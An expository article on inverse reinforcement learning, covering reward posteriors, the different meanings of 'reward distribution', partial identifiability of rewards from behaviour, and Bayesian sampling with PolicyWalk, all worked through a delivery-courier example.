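# Distributional inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a distribution over reward functions from behaviour

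## Inverse reinforcement learning and four meanings of "reward distribution"

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function that observed behaviour serves. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Researchers call the observed person, animal or program the expert, and its recorded behaviour the demonstrations.

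Suppose a courier company wants a delivery robot to work the way its couriers do. It has months of their logs, but nobody has written down how many minutes of lateness a courier would accept to avoid a flight of stairs. The usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour, given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), is that a small change in the surroundings can make a copied rule of action useless, while the preferences behind it still apply. If the city closes a bridge, a robot that only copied the couriers' routes would fail, but one that had learned their preference for flat streets could still choose a good detour. In the best-known early success, a remotely controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward function that researchers had inferred from an expert pilot's flying.

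*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces inverse reinforcement learning to Kalman's 1964 paper on when a linear control system is optimal. Control engineers call the problem inverse optimal control, and they and machine learning researchers have worked on it somewhat separately since. Arora and Doshi instead use "inverse optimal control" for inferring the expert's policy rather than its reward. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning: given an agent's behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, find the reward function that it is optimising.

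Two years later, Ng and Russell published three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, two for an expert whose whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded runs. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that has shaped the field, so they chose the one that best separates the expert's policy from other policies. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead kept all the candidates and gave each a probability.

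### Decision processes, returns and Q-values

Most of this work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the expert got there. An MDP has five parts:

- States $s$: where the courier is, what is in the bag, what time it is.
- Actions $a$: turn onto the canal path, take the main road, wait.
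- Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$: the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. At five o'clock, say, the main road leads into a traffic jam with probability 0.3.
- A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.
- The reward function $R(s,a)$: here, $-1$ for each stretch of riding and $+10$ for handing over the parcel.

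Some papers let the reward depend on the next state as well. Ramachandran and Amir let it depend on the state alone, because demonstrations usually carry little information about the worth of individual actions. In IRL the learner knows everything on the list except the reward function and, sometimes, the transition probabilities.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Main road before four, canal path after" is a policy. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one course of events:

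$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If the canal path takes two stretches of riding and then reaches the customer, its return is $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$.

The optimal Q-value of an action is the expected return of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Suppose the main road is quicker, with one stretch of riding before the door, but a jam makes the parcel miss its slot and earn nothing. At five o'clock the main road's Q-value is $-1 + 0.9 \times (0.7 \times 10) = 5.3$, so the canal path, at 6.2, is the better choice.

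### Fallible experts and the reward posterior

Real couriers sometimes take the worse road. Bayesian methods usually allow for this by assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$, the courier above takes each of the two roads half the time. At $\beta = 1$, the courier takes the canal path 71% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$, about 99%. When $\beta$ is positive, mistakes that lose more reward are less likely.

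In Bayesian statistics, the prior $p(r)$ is the learner's belief about the reward function before it sees any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the learner has no reason to favour any reward function, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior around zero if most states hardly matter, and a prior with its weight at the two extremes for tasks with a few goals and many unimportant states. The likelihood $p(D \mid r)$ is the probability of the demonstrations $D$ if $r$ were the expert's reward function. Under the Boltzmann model, it is the product of the choice probabilities above for each recorded decision. This assumes that the expert pursues reward instead of exploring and follows one policy throughout. A courier who is still trying out streets in the first week of the job violates both assumptions.

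The reward posterior combines prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule:

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

A reward function gets a high posterior probability if it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed choices likely. Dividing by $p(D)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

### Four distributions with one name

A "distribution over rewards" may mean the reward posterior or one of three other things, and the courier company could encounter all four in the same logs. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what a single draw from the distribution is.

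A courier, Ana, has stable preferences that the robot doesn't know. Each draw from the reward posterior is a complete reward function for Ana, with a specific reward for punctuality and specific penalties for stairs and rain. Ana has only one reward function, and the spread of the posterior represents the robot's uncertainty about which one it is. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more of Ana's logs will generally reduce it.

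How far they narrow it depends on where the logs come from. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data removes, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with how the field measures it. In Young's counterexample, a hidden bit determines the outcomes in one region, while all the training data come from another region where the outcomes are fair coin tosses. Those data carry no information about the bit, so the uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however much is collected, yet a single observation from the first region removes it. Young is writing about prediction in general, but Ana's logs can have the same gap. If she has only ever delivered in a district of bungalows, ten thousand more mornings there will leave the robot as unsure about stairs as before, whereas it could learn a good deal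 from one morning in a tower block with a broken lift. Some differences between reward functions also never show up in behaviour.

Ana's tips are random rewards. She rings the same bell with the same parcel and gets nothing on Monday and four euros on Tuesday. A draw from the distribution of such a reward is one number, for one state and action on one occasion. The spread comes from the customers. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more logs allow a more accurate estimate of its size but don't reduce it. Wu, Zhao and Wu argue in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that random rewards are common enough to need their own methods. They cite robots that handle fragile objects, where contact differs a little each time, and dopamine signals in animals, which vary considerably from trial to trial.

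Whether demonstrations can reveal that spread depends on the model of the expert. A Boltzmann-rational courier chooses using only Q-values, which average over the randomness, so the courier behaves the same way towards a customer who always tips two euros and one who tips nothing or four euros with equal probability. Bajgar and colleagues note that demonstrations in their own method carry information only about the expected reward. Wu and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of returns, where earlier methods compared averages. They also use the terms "prior" and "posterior" when fitting their random rewards, so the word "posterior" in an abstract does not settle which kind of uncertainty is meant.

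Suppose the company employs forty couriers, each with a stable reward function. Some avoid hills, and others avoid traffic. A draw from this population is a courier. Longer logs improve the estimate of each courier's reward function, and logs from more couriers improve the estimate of how reward functions vary across the population, but more data does not remove the differences between couriers. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews methods that range from inferring a separate reward function for every demonstration, linked by a shared prior, to sorting the demonstrations into a few types.

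A population can also serve as a prior. When a forty-first courier joins, the robot's best first guess is that she resembles the other forty. The variation in their rewards then represents the robot's uncertainty about hers, and this uncertainty does shrink as her logs come in.

The remaining candidate is a distribution of returns. Even if the robot knew Ana's reward function exactly and every customer tipped the same, her return would vary from run to run because of the traffic. In mid-morning the main road is clear with probability 0.8. Taking it then gives a return of 8 if it is clear and $-1$ otherwise, which averages 6.2. The canal path always gives 6.2, so the two actions have the same Q-value, but only the main road is risky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the random return as $Z(s,a)$, with the Q-value as its mean, $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)]$. A draw from this distribution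 is the total reward from one run, and collecting more logs does not reduce the variation caused by traffic.

The terminology is most confusing for this last object. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, which launched much of the current work on return distributions, call the distribution of the random return the "value distribution". Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same phrase for a distribution over the expected return when the learner does not know the transition probabilities. Each draw is the expected return under one plausible set of transition probabilities, which averages over the randomness in outcomes. The spread of the draws therefore reflects only uncertainty about the expected return and, unlike the spread of the random return, vanishes as data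 accumulate. Luis, Bottero and colleagues write that the two distributions have "fundamentally different meaning and utility".

The same confusion arises in IRL. A learner can draw reward functions from the posterior and compute one policy's expected return under each. The spread of those expected returns comes only from ignorance about the reward function. Bajgar and colleagues use this approach to score a policy by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Their cases are reward functions, and they take the worst 10%. Wu and colleagues also optimise a CVaR, at 5%, but their cases are returns, which vary with chance events during a run and with randomness in the reward. A policy chosen by the first measure would help protect the courier company if it had misread Ana, and one chosen by the second would help on a bad day on the road.

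These boundaries depend on the model and the data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can explain variation that looked like irreducible noise. If the state includes the weather, and customers tip more in the rain, part of the randomness in Ana's tips becomes predictable. If the logs omit the couriers' names, forty people with steady preferences can look like one person with erratic ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers should give up the aleatoric-epistemic split because it now covers too many different ideas. The split is still useful in IRL as long as an author says which model it is relative to and what counts as a draw.

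### Models that generate behaviour and models that generate rewards

Much recent work on IRL uses generative models, meaning models from which one can draw new examples. They do two quite different jobs.

Some models generate behaviour. When trained on the company's logs, such a model produces new delivery routes that resemble the couriers' own. These routes vary, but the variation isn't evidence of uncertainty about rewards. At $\beta = 1$, the five o'clock courier takes the canal path on 71% of days and the main road on the rest, even though the reward function is fixed. Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method since 2008, is an example of this approach. Wu and colleagues describe it as treating the expert's policy as a Boltzmann distribution over returns, and it recovers a single reward function.

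Other models generate reward functions. The same kind of network can represent the posterior for one courier or the population of all forty, depending only on the training data and objective. One draw from Ana's posterior might describe someone who hates stairs and doesn't mind rain, and the next someone with the opposite tastes. The robot can plan a route for each draw and compare the results. Its ignorance about Ana doesn't matter on streets where all the plans agree, but where they differ it has a reason to be careful or to ask her.

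## What behaviour cannot reveal about rewards

Ana's logs cannot fully determine her reward function, however long they grow. A reward function is partially identifiable when several candidates fit even unlimited data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general way to describe the remaining ambiguity and to check whether it matters for a given purpose.

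We can model a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. For courier logs, $f(R)$ is the policy of a courier whose reward function is $R$, with every choice probability known exactly. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two reward functions produce the same behaviour, so no learner can tell them apart from the logs. Grouping reward functions that give the same output divides the space of reward functions into classes, called the invariance partition of $f$. At best, a learner can use the logs to find the class that contains the courier's reward function, but cannot narrow it down further.

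An application is a second function, $g$, which returns what the company wants to compute from the reward function. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Suppose Ana always takes the best road. Her logs would look the same if every reward doubled, so they don't reveal the scale of her rewards. The company doesn't need the scale to find the best route, since doubling leaves that route unchanged. But the scale matters if the company wants to predict how often a Boltzmann-rational courier with Ana's tastes and $\beta = 1$ would take the canal path at five o'clock. The original rewards give 71%, and the doubled ones give 86%.

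If an object can't distinguish two reward functions, nothing computed from it can either. A Boltzmann-rational courier's Q-values determine her policy, so reward functions that give her the same Q-values also give her the same policy. A better algorithm can't remove this ambiguity, because the data lack the information needed to resolve it.

### Potential shaping, redistribution and scaling

Three changes to a reward function account for most of the ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the best known, potential shaping, in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and sets

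$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Entering a state adds its discounted potential to the reward, and leaving the state subtracts its potential. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and Ana rides from the depot to a kiosk, for a reward of 1, and then to the customer's door, for a reward of 0. If the kiosk has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0, the first reward becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 10$ and the second becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$. The return was $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ before the change and is $10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 1$ after it.

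So Ana may mildly like the first stretch of road, or she may love reaching the kiosk and hate leaving it. The second Ana has no more reason to stay at the kiosk than the first, because shaping also changes the reward for waiting. Each step spent there used to give a reward of 0 and now gives $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$, so waiting forever has a return of $-10$, the same as leaving. Under the original rewards, waiting and leaving both had a return of 0.

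The same cancellation happens on every trajectory. Ana gains a state's potential when she enters it and gives it back when she leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and the return becomes $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. All Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and the differences between actions do not change. Adding a constant to all rewards in a task that never ends is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

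S'-redistribution takes its name from $S'$, the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s').$$

At five o'clock the main road leads into a jam with probability 0.3, and riding it gives Ana a reward of $-1$ either way. Suppose the reward is instead $+20$ if she hits the jam and $-10$ if the road is clear. The expected reward is still $0.3 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 10 = -1$. A courier who likes traffic jams therefore chooses the same roads as one who is indifferent to them, as long as jams occur 30% of the time. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value without changing her choices.

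Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

### What each kind of expert leaves open

Besides the optimal expert and the Boltzmann-rational one, the field has a third standard model. A maximum-causal-entropy expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right],$$

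where the entropy $H$ is largest when all actions are equally likely and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, but with "soft" Q-values in place of optimal ones. A Boltzmann-rational courier values each road as if she would never make another mistake, whereas a maximum-causal-entropy courier allows for her own randomness later on.

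Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution or a combination of the two. The same is true of the maximum-causal-entropy policy. Both changes also preserve the optimal policy, as do positive scaling and many other changes. One can construct these other changes by choosing any new value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve any lower value.

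The table shows how each change affects the three policies, and how it affects the reward function's optimal policy in a new environment.

| Change to the reward function | Optimal policy | Boltzmann-rational policy | Maximum-causal-entropy policy | Optimal policy, new transition probabilities | Optimal policy, new discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | same | same | same | same | can change |
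| S'-redistribution | same | same | same | can change | same |
| Positive scaling | same | can change | can change | same | same |

A fallible expert therefore reveals more about rewards than a perfect one. If $\beta$ is 1 and Ana takes the canal path 71% of the time, the logarithm of her odds of taking it is 0.9, which equals the gap between the two routes' Q-values. A courier who always chose the better route would take the canal path every time, whether the gap was 0.9 or 900.

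*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and scaling. Unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy expert therefore determine the complete ranking of policies in that environment. An optimal expert's full set of best actions determines which policies are optimal, but generally not how the rest compare. If the expert shows only some of several equally good actions, the data may not be enough to identify all the optimal policies.

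The extra information comes from the exact form of the expert's mistakes. Doubling all rewards has the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational policy as doubling $\beta$, so a learner who doesn't know $\beta$ again cannot infer the scale of the rewards. Modelling the expert's mistakes wrongly in other ways can distort the inferred rewards more seriously (see the next section).

### When the environment changes

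Ambiguities that are harmless in one environment can do harm in another. Potential shaping is safe when only the transition probabilities change, because the potentials cancel along every trajectory, whatever its probability, but it isn't safe when the discount factor changes. Suppose Ana could also run an errand that has a reward of 3 and ends her shift. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the trip past the kiosk is worth 1 under both the original and the shaped rewards, so the errand is better under both. A robot that plans with $\gamma = 0.5$ still values the trip at 1 under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards of 10 and $-10$, it values the trip at $10 - 5 = 5$ and skips the errand.

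The reverse is true of S'-redistribution. A new discount factor does no harm, since the expected rewards are identical, but a change in the transition probabilities can. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 0.3 to 0.8. Under Ana's actual rewards, the main road is now worth $-1 + 0.9 \times (0.2 \times 10) = 0.8$, compared with 6.2 for the canal path. Under the redistributed rewards, the main road is worth 15.8, so the robot takes it.

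Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, any choice of expected rewards for the actions can be produced by some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate add that the difference between the two environments can be tiny. They measure the distance between reward functions from 0 to 1, based on how differently they rank policies, and show that every class of indistinguishable reward functions has a spread of 1 in the new environment.

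These are worst cases, and they need extreme rewards when the change is small. If the chance of a jam moves from 0.30 to 0.31, the redistributed rewards of $+20$ and $-10$ shift the expected reward by only 0.3. To shift it by 10, the two rewards would have to differ by 1,000. A learner can rule such cases out if it has good reason to think that no courier feels that strongly about traffic, but that reason cannot come from the logs.

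Writing the reward as $R(s,a)$, without the next state, leaves no reward to redistribute across next states, but it creates a problem in the shaping term. Since $R(s,a)$ cannot depend on the next state, $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ has to be replaced by its average over the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the potentials no longer cancel.

### The feasible set and how to shrink it

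The feasible set contains every reward function for which the assumed model of the expert predicts the expert's policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define this set for all three standard models and note that it is unbounded in each. For an optimal expert, the set as usually defined even contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because that function makes every action equally good.

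For a maximum-causal-entropy expert there is an explicit formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that such an expert's policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, where $Q$ is the soft Q-value and $V(s)$ is the value of the state, bonus included. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, rearranging gives

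$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

For any function $v$, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function. The reward functions obtained this way are the only ones that produce that policy.

The formula lets us count how many numbers behaviour leaves undetermined. A town with 100 junctions and four actions at each has 400 rewards. The four action probabilities at each junction must sum to one, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per junction, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each junction, and more data won't determine them.

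Setting $v = 0$ gives $R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Under this reward, Ana likes each turn for its own sake, regardless of where it leads, and the learner infers how much she likes it from how often she takes it. The reward fits her behaviour perfectly because it only restates her habits as preferences, but it is useless once the city closes the bridge, since the turn towards the bridge keeps its old reward. Cao and colleagues describe the challenge as disentangling immediate rewards from future ones.

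Cao and colleagues show that if two experts share a reward function but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that the only shaping terms common to both settings are constants. When the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

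Deadlines can also help the learner identify rewards. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this in 2021 for environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. If the learner knows what the final state is worth, it can use the policy one step before the deadline to infer how the immediate rewards compare within each state. It can then infer how the states compare with one another from how the policy changes at earlier steps. In a town without randomness, a deadline of $d + 1$ steps is enough if the courier can wait at the starting point and reach every other place within $d$ moves.

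The method needs a reward function that stays the same over time, and it fails in some layouts. For example, if every move takes the courier across the river, the learner can add $c$ to all rewards on one bank and subtract $c/\gamma$ from all rewards on the other without changing any of the courier's choices.

Later work has generalised these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and finds the same two sources of ambiguity, which are shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert never reaches. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one member of the feasible set and proves how accurately a learner can estimate it from finite data. The rule is a convention, so Ana's actual reward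 function may be a different member of the set.

### When the expert's rationality is also unknown

Some experts' behaviour leaves more of the reward function undetermined than shaping and redistribution would suggest, even when the learner knows how they decide. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, with a weight such as $1/(1+t)$ on a reward $t$ steps away, and this can reverse their preferences as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of buying a gym membership, exercising and then benefiting, with rewards of $-1$, $-16$ and $30$ at successive steps. Beforehand the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so they don't exercise. For agents that discount in any way other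 than exponentially, behaviour does not in general reveal enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner who doesn't know how the expert decides. It splits the expert into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the expert's skill and biases. The learner knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a robot adopts without knowing more than this, under some reward function it loses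 at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as short as any. Applied to Ana, they are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.
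- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she greedily takes the best immediate reward.
- She has the negative of that reward function and always picks the worst immediate reward.

If a pair fits Ana, running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to that program, so its length is close to the minimum. A sensible pair $(p, R)$ also has a counterpart of similar length, $(-p, -R)$, in which Ana wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans in the opposite way.

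The remaining step is to show that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but state it only as a conjecture. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a judgement about someone's rationality contains information that isn't in that person's behaviour.

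The argument depends more on this conjecture than on the twin. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability. If the twin's two minus signs add ten bits, the prior favours the sensible pair by about a thousand to one, even though the lengths are "comparable". But if describing a person's biases takes thousands of bits that the absurd pairs don't need, the prior heavily favours the absurd pairs.

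Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that one could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. Doing so would require already knowing the right answer. Their results cover languages that can express simple operations, such as negation and finding a maximum, in short programs.

Another objection is that people work out each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer rewards. They also respond to the idea that biases might be explained as the best use of a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved, arguing that this seems extremely difficult in practice and would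 equate human goals with those of evolution.

A more practical reply is to learn the planner from data under some restriction. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves welcomed an attempt that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps.

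The Boltzmann model has the learner assume, before seeing the logs, that Ana usually gets what she wants. The argument shows that without an assumption like this, the likelihood $p(D \mid r)$ has no definite value. It doesn't refute ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which never starts from simplicity alone.

### Why more data cannot replace the prior

A reward posterior represents all of this ambiguity, but it can't resolve it. For any two reward functions, Bayes' rule gives

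$$\frac{p(r_1 \mid D)}{p(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid r_1)}{p(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}.$$

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same policy, any set of demonstrations is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many demonstrations we observe.

For simplicity, we can treat the two stage rewards on the trip past the kiosk as the entire reward function. One candidate is $(1, 0)$, and its shaped version is $(10, -10)$. Under independent normal priors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5, the original candidate has about 54 times the density of the shaped one. With a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is 2.7. With a uniform prior between $-10$ and 10 it is 1, and with a uniform prior between $-5$ and 5 the shaped candidate is impossible. We can't use Ana's logs to choose among these four answers.

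By contrast, observations can distinguish reward functions that predict different behaviour. If one predicts that Ana takes the canal path 71% of the time, another predicts 50%, and the first is right, a hundred decisions will typically favour the first by thousands to one, enough to outweigh almost any reasonable prior.

In general, a learner can describe a reward function by its class $c$ in the invariance partition and its position $u$ within the class. The data depend only on the class, so

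$$p(c, u \mid D) = p(c \mid D)\; p(u \mid c).$$

Data sharpen the first factor and leave the second as the prior set it. Beliefs about $u$ can still shift overall, but only through links between positions and classes that were already in the prior. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't prove that behaviour has settled the question. The same holds for planners, because a learner that starts with equal weight on $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ can never learn from behaviour whether Ana likes being on time.

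The tolerance test checks whether all indistinguishable reward functions lead to the same answer. A posterior allows a graded version of the test, because draws from the posterior show how much of the probability lies on reward functions that send the robot the same way after the bridge closes. These proportions depend partly on the prior the company chose.

No prior is neutral in every respect. Lazzati and Metelli show that the uniform prior, which Ramachandran and Amir suggested for a learner without preferences, favours some policies over others before the learner sees any data. Suppose one street leads to a single shop and another to a choice of three, and only the shops carry rewards. If the learner draws those rewards independently from the same uniform distribution, the best shop is on the second street with probability three quarters. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that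 treat all policies alike, though not necessarily all reward functions, and use them to pick an average reward function for planning in new surroundings.

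## Computing the posterior by sampling

After choosing a prior, the courier company has to compute the posterior. The denominator in Bayes' rule sums the contributions of every possible reward function, which nobody can compute exactly except in a few special cases. The oldest workaround is to draw a large sample of reward functions from the posterior, which can be done without computing the sum.

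Any such method has to evaluate the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the Boltzmann choice probabilities of all $n$ recorded decisions:

$$p(D \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_r(s_i,a')}}.$$

The formula depends on the reward function $r$ only through the optimal Q-values, so the sampler has to recompute them for every new candidate, and this is most of the work. The transition probabilities also affect how probable the logs are, but they are the same for every candidate and cancel.

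### An inference at a fork

Ana comes to a fork in a park. The short way crosses wet grass and the long way is paved. Suppose the long way has a reward of 0, the short way has a reward of 1, 0 or $-1$ with equal prior probability, and $\beta = 2$. The trip ends after the fork, so each way's Q-value is its reward. Ana takes the long way.

If the short way were worth 1 to her, she would take the long way with probability $1/(1+e^{2}) = 0.12$. If she were indifferent, the probability would be 0.5, and if she disliked the grass, it would be 0.88. Multiplying each of these likelihoods by the prior of one third and dividing by the sum of the products gives the posterior. If she takes the long way a second time, we multiply by the same likelihoods again and renormalise.

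| Reward for the short way | Chance of taking the long way | Prior | After one trip | After two trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

One trip nearly rules out that Ana loves grass but gives little evidence about whether she dislikes it or doesn't care. The probability that she takes the long way next time rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

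All the information in Ana's choice comes from the option she turned down. The long way has a Q-value of 0 under every candidate reward function, so the numerator of the likelihood is always 1 and only the denominator differs. Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood as $e^{\beta E}/Z$, where $E$ is the sum of the Q-values of the chosen actions and $Z$ is a "normalizing constant". But $Z$ changes with the reward function. If it were dropped as a constant, the likelihood would be 1 for every candidate, and Ana's choice would have no effect on the posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write the denominators out in full in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

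### Choosing a prior

If the company initially thought that hardly anyone minds grass, it might give the three candidates prior probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The posterior probability of dislike would then be only 0.24 after one trip on the long way, but 0.98 after ten such trips, compared with more than 0.99 under the equal prior. The prior matters less here as trips accumulate because the candidates predict different behaviour.

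Some older methods have an implicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

The most probable reward function can be a poor summary of the posterior, though. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, the expert's preferred action leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward at any of them would explain the choice, so the posterior has several peaks. They prefer the posterior mean, which assigns some reward to all three states, although it doesn't match any single explanation.

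A prior can also link the rewards of different states. Ramachandran and Amir tried this on computer-generated dungeon games, in which a player collects treasure and avoids guards. Two situations that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, often have similar rewards. Their prior, based on the Ising model of magnetism, has a term for each pair of neighbouring situations that can make similar rewards more probable. It recovered the rewards significantly better than uniform and normal priors that treated every situation separately. The gain depended on real knowledge about dungeons, so it supports using such knowledge where it exists, rather than using this prior in general.

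### PolicyWalk

The company can compute the posterior by hand for three candidates, but 100 junctions with ten possible rewards at each give $10^{100}$ candidates, too many to list. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids listing them by taking a random walk through the space of reward functions. The rule for each step ensures that, in the long run, the walk spends time at each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability.

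The rule for a step depends only on the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which the denominator $p(D)$ cancels. After Ana's first trip, the walk always accepts a proposed move from indifference to dislike of grass, because dislike is more probable. It accepts a proposed move back with probability $0.33/0.59 \approx 0.57$. If the walk proposes both moves equally often, it will spend 0.57 times as long at indifference as at dislike, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

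Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, applies this idea to a grid of reward functions, with one reward per state and a spacing of $\delta$:

1. Start from a random reward function on the grid and find its optimal policy by policy iteration. This method computes the values of a policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
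3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards.
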